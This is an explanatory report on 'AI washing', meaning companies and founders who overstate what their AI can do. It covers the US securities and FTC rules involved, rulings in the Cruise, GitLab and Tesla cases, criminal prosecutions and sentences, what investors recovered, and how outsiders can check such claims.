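An honest company may refuse to demonstrate its product before a sale. Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered airplane in December 1903, but they feared that rivals would copy it and refused for years to show it to buyers who hadn't signed a contract. Many people in Europe thought they were bluffing until Wilbur flew in public in France in August 1908. Instead of a demonstration, the brothers offered a contract under which the buyer would pay only if the machine performed. They would have lost the sale if they had been lying, so the offer was better evidence than any photograph.

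A secretive company can make a similar offer, or let a neutral laboratory run the trial and report only the rates. Prosecutors allege that Saniger called Nate's automation data a "trade secret". The software's method might well have been a trade secret, but a competitor would have learned very little from a single percentage.

A startup that openly relies on people can look worse than it is, because a rival that doesn't mention human workers may have more of them. Similarly, investors who mark a startup down because its robot dropped a shirt in a live demonstration give other founders a reason to show an edited video instead.

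Sceptics can also be wrong about the technology. On November 5, 2025, the Chinese carmaker Xpeng unveiled IRON, a humanoid robot that walked so naturally that people suspected it was a woman in a suit. New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025) reports that within 24 hours an engineer cut open its leg on stage, exposing wires and motors, and the robot then walked off. Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* reports that Xpeng expected to use the first robots in its own showrooms in 2026 and ruled out household chores for now.

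Cutting the robot's leg open was an excellent test of whether a person was inside, but it could not show whether the robot was choosing its own steps, replaying a recorded walk or being steered by someone with a remote control.

Some people concluded from Tesla's missed deadlines that its cars would never carry passengers without a monitor, and they were also wrong. Doubting that a company can do something today doesn't justify confidently predicting that it never will.

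### What outsiders can check

A job applicant, customer or reporter can't demand a company's logs or write to its bank, but some useful evidence is public.

Filings are a good place to start. A US startup that announces a $100 million private round has often filed a Form D giving the amount sold so far, though some companies use exemptions that don't require one. Foreign subsidiaries may have to publish accounts even when the American parent doesn't. Hindenburg used such records against iLearningEngines.

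Job advertisements show what kind of work a company needs people to do. A startup that claims to have automated its back office but keeps advertising for night-shift data-entry clerks may still be using people to do the work. Wen and Guo treated a lack of advertisements for AI staff as a warning sign, though a small company may hire through friends.

California publishes a list of the companies allowed to test vehicles without a driver. A company that claims to run empty cars on the state's public roads but isn't on the list is either exaggerating or breaking the rules. Being on the list doesn't show how many driverless miles a company has covered.

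Court records can reveal unpaid suppliers and employees as well as fraud charges, and they show whether an accusation has been proved. For GameOn, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Alexander Beckman et al* lists a jury trial for September 13, 2027, though the parties may agree on guilty pleas instead.

Users can run small tests. Anyone who timed orders through Nate in 2021 could have noticed that some were placed hours after the user tapped to buy, and Fynn needed only a few hours to identify the model inside Composer 2. Outsiders can also rerun a benchmark if the model is publicly available. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compares developers' reported scores with those from its own runs under controlled settings.

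## When a false claim about AI breaks the law

Suppose an investor's trial shows that the invoice startup automates 10 invoices in 100, after the founder promised 95. An investor who hasn't paid yet can walk away, but one who already has will want to know whether the founder broke the law. That depends on more than the size of the shortfall.

### What an investor or the government has to prove

The main US rule against lying to investors is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It covers the purchase or sale of "any security", including shares in a five-person startup. Quinn Emanuel cites, for example, a December 2023 case in which the SEC charged the former chief executive of Stimwave, a medical-device startup, with a $41 million fraud.

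What the accuser has to prove depends on who brings the case. The last column covers the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising.

| | Investor suing under Rule 10b-5 | SEC under Rule 10b-5 | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a claim made without evidence |
| Material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scienter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reliance on the claim | Yes | No | No |
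| Loss caused by the claim | Yes | No | No |

The SEC can also bring some charges that require proof only of negligence, as it did against Presto. Prosecutors have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. If a startup claims to automate 95% of its work but really automates 10%, the true rate is plainly material because it multiplies the wage bill. A true rate of 94% probably wouldn't be material.

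Securities fraud requires scienter, so a founder who honestly misread a dashboard has not committed it, even if investors lost all their money because of the error. Recklessness can be enough, but courts use the term for something much worse than carelessness, such as ignoring several obvious warnings.

Investors can show reliance more easily against a listed company than against a startup. Courts presume that the price of a heavily traded share reflects public statements, and that anyone who bought at that price relied on them. Startup investors have no such market price, so they must show that the false claim influenced their own decision, for instance with the pitch deck they received or an email that answered their question.

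The investor must also show that the lie caused the loss. If the startup fails because a cheaper rival took its customers, its false automation rate may have had little to do with the loss. An investor generally has to sue within two years of discovering the fraud and no more than five years after it happened. Someone who bought Joonko shares in early 2018 because of a false claim could have run out of time before the alleged scheme came to light in 2023.

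A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, makes private suits even harder. Investors' complaints must state specific facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before the investors can see any internal documents. The Supreme Court has held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

### Praise, opinions and predictions

Much of a founder's pitch is praise for the product, opinion and prediction, which courts treat differently from statements of fact. Vague praise, known as puffery, can't support a suit.

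An opinion is harder to challenge in court than a statement of fact, because a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong isn't necessarily a false statement. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court described three ways an opinion can still mislead. The speaker may not hold it. It may contain a false fact, as when a founder says, "I believe our own model is the most accurate," and the company has no model. Or the speaker may leave out facts about its basis that a listener would expect to hear, such as engineers' warnings to the founder that the claim was wrong.

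The 1995 law gives predictions special protection. A company isn't liable for a forecast that came with meaningful warnings, even if the speaker knew it was false. Without those warnings, the company is liable only if investors can show that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The protection doesn't cover claims about the present, and a warning that something "might" go wrong doesn't help much if it already has.

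This protection is of limited use to startups. It covers only companies that already report to the SEC, excludes IPOs, and applies only in private suits, not in cases brought by the SEC or prosecutors. A startup founder can still argue that clear warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone.

### Cruise: "fully driverless" and "Level 4"

In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in eastern Michigan ruled on GM and Cruise's request to dismiss a suit by investors who had bought GM shares between February 2021 and November 2023. The investors alleged that GM and Cruise executives had exaggerated what Cruise's cars could do. Because she was deciding whether to dismiss the case, the judge had to take their factual allegations as true.

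According to FindLaw's copy of the ruling in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, the investors argued that "fully driverless" meant the cars drove without any human input. Judge Kumar disagreed and dismissed those claims. GM had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant nobody was in the driver's seat, and Cruise's safety report had described its remote operators. The New York Times's figure of 1.5 workers per car was also consistent with an empty driver's seat.

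The "Level 4" claims survived because the term has a technical definition, and the investors alleged facts suggesting that Cruise's cars didn't meet it. A Level 4 system must bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue, but Cruise's cars allegedly stalled in traffic lanes and blocked emergency vehicles until someone fetched them. A Level 4 system must also do all the driving within its stated conditions, but the investors alleged that remote operators had taken over part of the driving 2–4% of the time, for example by directing cars to reverse or make U-turns.

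The percentage came from chief executive Kyle Vogt. This part of the claim may fail if Cruise can prove that its remote staff only gave directions, because Level 4 allows remote assistance.

Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, used another phrase, "the human out of the loop". Judge Kumar accepted that investors could take this to mean no human input, but dismissed the claim because they hadn't shown that Ammann knew otherwise. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, lists it among the claims that the judge declined to dismiss, which is true only on the question of falsity.

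The judge assessed each executive's scienter separately. Vogt and Cruise's chief operating officer allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote operators stepped in, so they had reason to know that the "Level 4" claim was wrong. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board and got general updates, but the investors identified no report from which she would have learned this.

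The investors' challenge to claims that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver" failed because the investors gave no comparable figure for human drivers. They calculated that cars with Cruise's record, driven as much as the whole public drives, would hit more than 27 children a day, but the judge couldn't tell whether human drivers were better or worse.

In February 2026 Kumar dismissed the rest of the case against GM and its executives, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's own lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) explains that GM and its executives hadn't made the remaining statements, which were about being ready to run a robotaxi business without more research. Cruise remained a defendant because its public statements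 affected the price of GM's stock, even though the investors had bought shares in GM and not in Cruise.

### GitLab: "we believe"

GitLab sells a platform for writing and managing software. Its shares fell 21% on March 5, 2024, after it forecast slower growth. Investors sued, alleging that it had overstated its AI features and the demand for them.

In *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California classed "We feel good about our ability to compete" as puffery. The judge treated a promise that a feature would be "generally available in our December product release" as a forecast with adequate warnings attached. Many of the statements included words such as "we believe" or "I think", which marked them as optimism.

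GitLab had also made claims that anyone could check, such as having 14 AI features available to customers. The investors lost on those too, because they didn't identify any features that were missing. A former employee, asked whether the AI products matched the company's public statements, said they weren't there yet, but didn't say which products fell short or how. Another witness said customers who keep their systems off the internet couldn't use the AI features, but GitLab had already disclosed that many of them ran in its cloud.

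The judge gave the investors a chance to rewrite their complaint. By January 2026 they had agreed to drop it, according to Bloomberg Law's *GitLab Shareholder Drops Suit Against Executives Over AI Demand* (2026).

### Tesla: warnings about complexity

Investors also sued Tesla and Elon Musk over statements about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. Three Ninth Circuit appeal judges upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). Their decision doesn't bind other courts.

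The judges read Musk's safety claims as saying that a driver using Tesla's technology is safer than one without it, since Tesla said the technology needed "a fully attentive driver". They found that his phrase "capable of zero intervention drives" didn't suggest full autonomy, because he had said he still had to intervene. At least four of his eight predicted dates were clearly opinions, and the investors offered no facts showing that he didn't believe them.

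The judges also found no strong inference of scienter. Tesla had repeatedly warned that its technology was complex and might not progress as quickly as planned, and the judges held that these warnings undermined any inference of intent. Musk was closely involved in the engineering, but the investors couldn't point to any particular fact he had learned through that work that made his statements false. He had sold a large part of his available shares, but only after the alleged truth came out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter.

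The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). A separate class action by Tesla buyers has gone better for the plaintiffs so far. Tesla appealed in that case, and a business group asked to file a brief supporting the company (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Losavio v. Tesla Inc*).

### Do these rulings reward vagueness?

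Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) discuss the Cruise case in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*. In their reading, "fully driverless" and "Level 4" meant much the same thing, yet only the technical term left Cruise open to a suit. They expect companies to drift toward broader, less precise descriptions, which they call unfortunate. All three are lawyers at Cooley, a firm that advises technology companies.

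The Cruise ruling supports this less than it seems to. Pao and colleagues suggest that courts dismiss plain-English claims as puffery, but Kumar treated "fully driverless" as a factual claim and found no facts to contradict it. GitLab's claim to have 14 AI features was also precise, but it didn't hurt the company because nobody could show it was false. Precision hurt Cruise because its cars allegedly didn't meet the definition the company had used.

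But an honest company also has some reason to be vague. Even a true technical claim may take years to defend in court, because a judge can't settle a dispute over engineering standards from the complaint alone.

The Tesla decision is the critics' strongest example. A car that completes one drive without interventions after 19 failed attempts is still "capable of" such a drive, and a selected video misleads in the same way. Ordinary investors may well have understood the phrase as a much stronger claim. The judges were entitled to read it alongside Musk's admission that he still intervened, but not everyone who heard the phrase would have heard the admission.

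Even so, the biggest obstacle for the investors suing GitLab and Tesla was a lack of inside evidence, not vague language. Kumar distinguished Vogt from Musk on this ground because the investors suing Cruise could name the reports that Vogt received. Alston & Bird describes another case in which a judge largely credited claims, backed by IT and supply-chain employees, that a company's system relied on manual computations and needed 100 IT employees to maintain it.

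Unlike most public shareholders, private investors can also respond to a vague claim by asking for the automation rate in writing before they pay. A founder who replies with a number has made a statement of fact. A vague reply, such as "we feel good about our progress", is also informative.

### A pitch deck in a Delaware court

Investors can also sue for fraud under state law, and one who did so over a startup's AI claims won without a trial. In 2020 Kevin Kulak lent $250,000 to Movado PT Technologies, a startup developing a phone app for physical therapy. The company claimed in its pitch deck that its software "provides fully autonomous exercise coach" and that the app watched users to check their posture.

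Delaware's chief business judge, McCormick (2026), found in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On* that the company didn't have a working product at the time. Keren-Or On, a co-founder who prepared the deck, admitted this under oath and described the autonomous platform as a "vision", but the deck didn't say the technology was unfinished. Her brother Itzik, who sent it to Kulak, said he wasn't a technical person and invoked his right against self-incrimination 18 times when lawyers asked whether the technology had worked. McCormick found that Keren-Or had known the claims were false and that Itzik had at least been reckless.

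Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) presents the ruling as a sign that Delaware courts won't always excuse AI claims as puffery. This matters because many startups incorporate in Delaware. But the case was unusually easy because the Ons' lawyer had withdrawn, they had failed to preserve evidence, and one of them had admitted the central fact. A founder whose app partly worked would have more grounds for a defense.

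In the same month, another Delaware ruling, about a startup called Maisonette, dealt with when directors, and when the investors who appointed them, are liable for what a pitch deck says. O'Melveny's *Investor and Board Designee Liability Risks in Venture Capital Financings* (2026) gives the details.

### Evidence before advertising

Consumer law is stricter than securities law in one way. An investor who sues has to show that a claim was false, but the FTC can act against a company that had no good evidence when it made the claim, even if the claim might turn out to be true. If the invoice startup advertises "95 in 100" without having measured it, the FTC can bring a case without finding out the real figure.

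In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that used AI to deceive people or exaggerated what it could do. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot was as good as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

The campaign continued after the government changed. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen AI-washing cases from 2024 to May 2026. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) conflicts with that count, reporting that the FTC started more than a dozen in 2025 alone. Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to other businesses. This matters for startups because most of those in this account sold to companies, and business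 customers get the same protection as shoppers.

The thirteenth case was against CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms. They allegedly told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" listened to conversations through people's smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the tool didn't exist, and the firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers at a large markup. They agreed to pay a total of $930,000. The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving CMG the misleading sales material, so a startup can be charged over marketing material that another company uses.

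Victims often recover little. Air AI sold software that it said could replace customer service staff, and told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days. The FTC put customers' losses at about $19 million. CFO Dive reports that the 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, but Air AI's operators couldn't pay it and will pay $50,000 instead. That is about a quarter of a cent for each dollar lost. The settlement also bans the operators from selling business opportunities.

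In December 2025 the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, one of the original Operation AI Comply companies. Rytr's writing tool could produce fake product reviews, and the FTC had charged it with giving its users the means to deceive. The agency now considers that charge too broad, and it cited a White House instruction to review cases that burden AI innovation. The FTC hadn't accused Rytr of overstating what its software could do, so the reversal wasn't a retreat on AI washing. The CMG case, five months later, was about that kind of false claim.

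### The SEC's AI cases and its falling totals

The SEC settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments, and Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. In guidance that June, which did not create a new rule, SEC staff said that companies should have a reasonable basis for their claims about AI's prospects and should say whether they are already using AI or only planning to.

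In 2025 the SEC set up a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, which treats false claims about AI as a priority. That December, the agency's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, but the recommendation isn't a rule, so startups can still use the label loosely.

David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he told Reuters, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters didn't name any company under examination. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency is also looking for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media.

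Less than two weeks later the SEC (2026) announced that it had brought fewer cases in the year to September 2026. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares three years:

| Year to September | Enforcement actions | Civil penalties | Money returned to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $2.1 billion | $345 million |
| 2025 | 456 | $1.3 billion, as adjusted by the SEC | $262 million |
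| 2026 | 348 | $343 million | $731 million |

The number of actions fell by 40% in two years. Of the 348 actions, 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people after a conviction or court order. The other 235 were new cases across the whole financial industry.

The SEC says it is concentrating on serious fraud and on charging individuals, and two-thirds of the new cases named at least one person. WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC, warns its clients not to assume that the lower numbers mean lower risk. Both may be right, but a startup founder considering whether to lie has less to fear from an agency that brings fewer cases, unless AI cases are an exception. The totals don't show whether they are, because they combine AI cases with all others, from insider trading to bad record-keeping.

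### More class actions over AI

Investors filed 7 class actions related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. They filed another 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) projects 30 AI-related securities class actions for the full year. That may be too high, because filings can slow in the second half. In 2025 investors filed 12 in the first half and only 4 in the second, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*, so doubling the first-half count would have predicted 24 for the year instead of the actual 16.

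AI cases made up 13% of the main category of class actions in early 2026 but almost three-quarters of the alleged losses. Those losses mostly measure how far share prices fell, so a few very large companies can dominate the total. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor who works on the count, attributed the imbalance to "a small number of high-impact matters" in Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026).

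A filing is only an accusation, and judges dismiss many of them. Mealey's (2026) reported that in April 2026 a New Jersey judge dismissed a suit over a data company's AI claims because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that the statements were false, that they were made with intent to deceive or recklessly, or that they caused a loss. Filing counts are also a poor guide to fraud at startups, whose investors are usually few enough to sue on their own or settle quietly.

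### Britain and the European Union

Britain's main law against lying to investors is the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A person commits fraud by dishonestly making a statement that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause someone a loss. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that anybody believed the statement or lost money, so a founder could be guilty over a false pitch that every investor turned down. The act applies equally to private and listed companies.

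Since April 2025, Britain's competition regulator has been able, without going to court first, to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unlawful advertising to consumers.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets national authorities demand evidence for a factual claim made to consumers and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company can't supply it, which is close to the FTC's approach. A separate directive on misleading advertising has a similar rule for claims made to businesses. The EU's main law on false information for investors, the Market Abuse Regulation, covers traded securities, so a private startup's pitch to a venture fund falls mostly under national fraud law.

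## What happened to founders, companies and investors

Most of the criminal cases against AI founders were still open in December 2026, and the charges in them are allegations. In the few cases that have ended, the founders received short prison terms, and there is little sign that investors got their money back.

| Company | Money raised | Criminal charges | Latest status | What investors got back |
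|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Over $40 million | Securities and wire fraud | Founder pleaded not guilty; no trial yet | Almost nothing, according to the indictment |
| iLearningEngines | Listed company, worth $1.5 billion at its peak | Financial crimes enterprise, securities and wire fraud | Two former executives indicted in April 2026 | Company in liquidation; investors' suit dismissed |
| GameOn | Over $60 million | Conspiracy, fraud, identity theft | Not-guilty pleas; trial set for September 2027 | None reported |
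| Joonko | At least $21 million, the SEC alleges | Securities and wire fraud | Founder charged in June 2024 | None reported |
| AllHere | Nearly $10 million | Securities and wire fraud, aggravated identity theft | Founder in talks with prosecutors in April 2025 | None reported; company bankrupt |
| Kubient | $20.7 million in its second share sale | Securities fraud | Former chief pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison | None reported |
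| SKAEL | Over $40 million | Securities and wire fraud | Founder pleaded guilty; apparently one year in prison | None reported; the SEC sought repayment |
| Nikola | Listed company | Securities and wire fraud | Founder convicted in 2022, pardoned in March 2025 | Company agreed to a $125 million penalty, then went bankrupt |

### Cases still waiting for a verdict

Albert Saniger of Nate waived extradition from Spain. His lawyers had until September 2026 to file pretrial motions, and no outcome of the November 5 conference had been reported by early December. Each of his two charges carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. The SEC's civil case has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him court papers in Spain under an international treaty. The SEC wants him to repay money, pay a penalty and be banned from running public companies.

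Quinn Emanuel calls the case against Saniger the first over AI disclosures to head toward a trial instead of a settlement. The SEC's earlier settlements let companies neither admit nor deny the findings, so no court had to decide how far the law reaches. If Saniger pleads guilty before a trial, that question will remain undecided.

The two former iLearningEngines executives face the heaviest charge. One of the ten counts is running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, which carries up to life in prison (Stempel, 2026, *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud*). The statutory minimum is ten years, so a conviction on that count would bring a far longer sentence than any AI founder in the table has received.

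The GameOn case shows how slowly these prosecutions can move. Stempel reports in *Founder of AI chatbot startup GameOn indicted for fraud in San Francisco* that Alexander Beckman faces 23 counts and his wife, Valerie Lau Beckman, faces 16. In May 2026 their lawyers asked to leave the case and the judge canceled all the trial dates, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Alexander Beckman et al, 25-CR-00012 RFL*. The new trial date is 32 months after the indictment, though guilty pleas could end the case sooner.

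AllHere sold AI chatbots to schools. According to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*, prosecutors accuse its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, of lying about revenue and spending some of the investors' money on her wedding and a house. The charges in the Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) include aggravated identity theft, which adds a fixed two years to any other sentence. Defendants facing that charge have a strong reason to negotiate, since prosecutors can drop it in a plea deal.

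### Short sentences, and one pardon

Paul Roberts of Kubient, who reported the results of a test that never took place, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Federal inmates can earn up to 54 days off per year for good conduct, but only if their sentence is longer than a year. The extra day therefore meant Roberts could expect to serve about ten months, less than someone sentenced to exactly a year.

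In November 2025, a federal judge in California sentenced the founder of an AI business-automation company to one year in prison (Eslinger, 2025, *AI Startup CEO Gets 1-Year Sentence For $40M Fraud*). The description fits Baba Nadimpalli of SKAEL, who had pleaded guilty earlier that year to securities fraud and wire fraud. He also admitted giving an investor false banking information that showed customer payments the company had never received, according to Investment Executive.

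Prosecutors say Nadimpalli raised $40 million, and the SEC says more than $30 million. The totals probably differ because prosecutors counted three funding rounds starting in January 2020, whereas the SEC's *Baba Nadimpalli* (2024) covers a period that starts a year later.

One year is well below the federal sentencing guideline range for a loss of that size. Under the guidelines in force in 2025, a fraud started at offense level 7. A loss between $25 million and $65 million added 22 levels, and a prompt guilty plea subtracted 3. For a first offender, the resulting level of 26 had a recommended range of 63 to 78 months. Judges have to consult the guidelines but can go below them, and the judge may also have counted a smaller loss than the amount raised.

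A jury convicted Trevor Milton of Nikola in October 2022 over what he had told investors, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He remained free during his appeal and will serve no time because President Trump gave him a full and unconditional pardon in March 2025. Prosecutors had asked the judge to make Milton pay shareholders about $680 million, but the judge had not ordered any payment before the pardon.

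### Longer sentences elsewhere

Founders of startups outside AI have received some much longer sentences, but not all of them have.

| Person and business | Size of the fraud or company | Plea or trial | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Roberts, Kubient (AI) | $20.7 million in its second share sale | Plea | A year and a day |
| Baba Nadimpalli, SKAEL (AI) | $40 million raised | Plea | Apparently one year |
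| Manish Lachwani, HeadSpin (app testing) | Over $100 million raised | Plea | 18 months |
| Shaukat Shamim, YouPlus (AI) | Not comparable | Plea | 30 months |
| Mina Tadrus, hedge fund (supposedly AI) | $5.7 million fraud | Plea | 30 months |
| Trevor Milton, Nikola (trucks) | Listed company | Trial | 4 years, then pardoned |
| Charlie Javice, Frank (student aid) | Sold to JPMorgan for $175 million | Trial | About 7 years |
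| Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos (blood tests) | Over $700 million raised | Trial | About 11 years |
| Neil Chandran, technology investment scheme | $21.7 million in restitution | Plea | 11 years 4 months |

Prison sentences were not proportional to the amount of money involved. Lachwani, whose company raised more than $100 million, got 18 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*. Tadrus got 30 months for a fraud less than a tenth of that size. The IRS's *Founder of purported artificial intelligence-powered hedge fund sentenced to 30 months* (2025) explains that he had claimed AI-based trading models ran his fund. An AI label doesn't seem to make much difference either way. Shamim ran an AI startup and got more time than Lachwani, who did not, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced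 To 2.5 Years In Prison*.

Pleading guilty seems to affect sentence length more. Of the five AI and software founders who pleaded guilty, four got between one and two and a half years, as did the fifth if the California sentence was Nadimpalli's. The three who went to trial got between four and eleven years. But they were also accused of deceiving very large investors, a big bank or the stock market, and the judges may have given them longer sentences for that reason. Nine cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

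Chandran is the exception, since he pleaded guilty and still got more than eleven years in prison. According to the Department of Justice, he and a co-defendant took money from thousands of investors and spent it on houses and dozens of luxury vehicles. Victims who lose their savings can make a strong impression at a hearing, and the sentencing guidelines add time for causing them serious hardship. Venture funds spread their investments over many companies, so a founder who lies only to funds may have a better chance of a short sentence.

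### What investors get back

A prison sentence doesn't repay investors, but they can recover money from the company, the founder or someone else who helped with the sale, such as a bank or an insurer.

The company often has little left by then. In March 2025 the bankrupt iLearningEngines gave up on reorganizing and moved to liquidation, in which a trustee sells whatever is left and pays lenders before shareholders. The company's shareholders also lost their class action. According to Miller & Chevalier, the court found they hadn't adequately shown a right to sue.

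Investors recover much more if somebody catches the fraud while the company still has cash. At HeadSpin, the board investigated in 2020, removed Lachwani, cut the company's valuation from $1.1 billion to about $300 million and returned much of the money to the investors he had misled. The SEC took these steps into account and didn't fine the company. TuSimple also had enough cash and insurance to settle with its shareholders.

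Judges can order founders to repay victims, which is called restitution. Tadrus owes $4.2 million of the $5.7 million he took. Chandran and two co-defendants owe $21.7 million between them, and each is responsible for the whole sum, according to the Department of Justice. However, the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Federal Criminal Restitution* (2018) that victims were still owed $110 billion under federal orders, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible because the offenders couldn't pay. Similarly, Air AI's operators could pay almost none of the judgment against the company.

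Nikola's $125 million penalty was the largest in these cases. The company paid it from its own funds, so anyone who still owned Nikola shares helped pay for a deception aimed at shareholders. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, five weeks before its founder was pardoned.

### Whether the penalties deter anyone

News reports about new charges usually quote the maximum sentence. TechSpot, for example, wrote that Alexander Beckman could face more than 60 years in prison and his wife more than 80. Judges almost never add up the maximum for each charge this way, so a founder's likely sentence is much shorter.

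The expected prison sentence is lower still because not every fraud is discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that at least two thirds of frauds at large listed companies stay hidden in normal times. If one in three startup frauds were discovered and each led to a year in prison, a founder who lied would face an average of four months. That assumes prosecutors charge every exposed fraud, which they don't.

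Doubling either the sentence or the chance of detection would raise the average to eight months, but the two changes probably wouldn't deter people equally. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on crime in general, finds that people respond much more to the certainty of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. If the same holds for founders, investors may prevent more lies by asking to see the automation dashboard than judges would by adding two years to a sentence.

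The founders with the most reason to lie are also hard to deter. Suppose a startup has three months of cash left and its software doesn't work. If the founder admits this, the company closes and the founder's 20% stake is worth nothing. If a lie keeps the company open for two more years and gives it a 5% chance of being worth $500 million, the stake is worth $5 million on average, ignoring dilution. A founder who wrongly thinks the chance is 50% will value the stake at $50 million. Such a founder also expects the product to work before anyone finds out, so a penalty for failed frauds does little to deter them. Prosecutors accept that Saniger wanted to automate Nate's purchases, so he may have reasoned this way if their account is right.

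Penalties probably have more effect on established companies, which have lawyers, insurers and something to lose. Quinn Emanuel advises clients to have a reasonable basis for any AI claim before making it, and to take special care with figures that anyone can check. Debevoise expects prosecutors to bring more cases against companies that market themselves on AI. Law firms have a financial interest in worrying their clients, but their advice reaches people who can change what a company publishes.

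The penalties may well reduce careless exaggeration at big companies while doing little to deter a founder who is running out of money. Nobody has measured either effect for AI claims. We can't tell from the number of cases, because more prosecutions could mean more fraud, more detection or more interest from prosecutors.

### Founders who raised money again

Investors can't hold a guilty plea against a founder if they don't know about it. Arya Bolurfrushan, who founded an AI startup that has raised more than $60 million, secretly pleaded guilty in June 2025 to conspiracy in an insider trading scheme built on tips about mergers. He kept making deals before prosecutors unsealed the documents in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI startup CEO kept doing deals after secret fraud plea* (2026). Prosecutors recommended two years in prison and nearly $1 million in forfeitures.

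His crime did not involve his startup's technology. Prosecutors often keep a plea sealed while the defendant helps them investigate others. That may be a good reason, but for about a year the people he was dealing with couldn't have found his conviction in any court record.

Founders who left their companies in a public dispute, but without a criminal charge, have found new backers. Kyle Vogt resigned from Cruise in November 2023, and by the following May he had raised $150 million for the Bot Company, which is developing household robots. Xiaodi Hou, whom TuSimple fired in 2022 and who denies wrongdoing, started another self-driving truck company, Bot Auto. Investors may have judged that the two men's engineering experience outweighed the disputes, which is defensible because nobody accused either of making up a product.

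A fraud conviction is a bigger obstacle because a company generally can't use Rule 506, the exemption behind most private share sales, if one of its directors or executives was convicted of securities fraud in the past ten years. It can still try to sell shares under other exemptions or ask the SEC for a waiver. The SEC often requests a ban on serving as an officer or director, as it did against Saniger, but the ban covers only companies that report to the agency. A banned founder can still run a private startup, the kind of company where most of the conduct in these cases took place.

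The investors' reputations seem to have suffered less than the founders'. Coatue and Forerunner backed Nate, and Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund backed Builder.ai, but there is little evidence that these investments made it harder for any of them to invest elsewhere. Startups compete for their money, and few founders would turn it down because the investor had once missed a fraud.

### Customers' judgments of AI washing

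Customers could also punish a company by leaving, but Nate closed before its founder was charged, and iLearningEngines had already gone bankrupt. Evidence about customers therefore comes mainly from asking people how they would react.

In *AI-washing* (2025), the marketing researchers Greg Nyilasy and Harsha Gangadharbatla ran an experiment with 401 people. They varied whether a company said it used AI and whether it did. In two of the four combinations, the company was honest. In the other two, it claimed to use AI when it didn't, or denied using AI when it did.

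Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found that people judged a company that falsely denied using AI more harshly than one that truthfully said it used none, and that a sense of betrayal explained the harsher judgments. Falsely claiming to use AI made no detectable difference.

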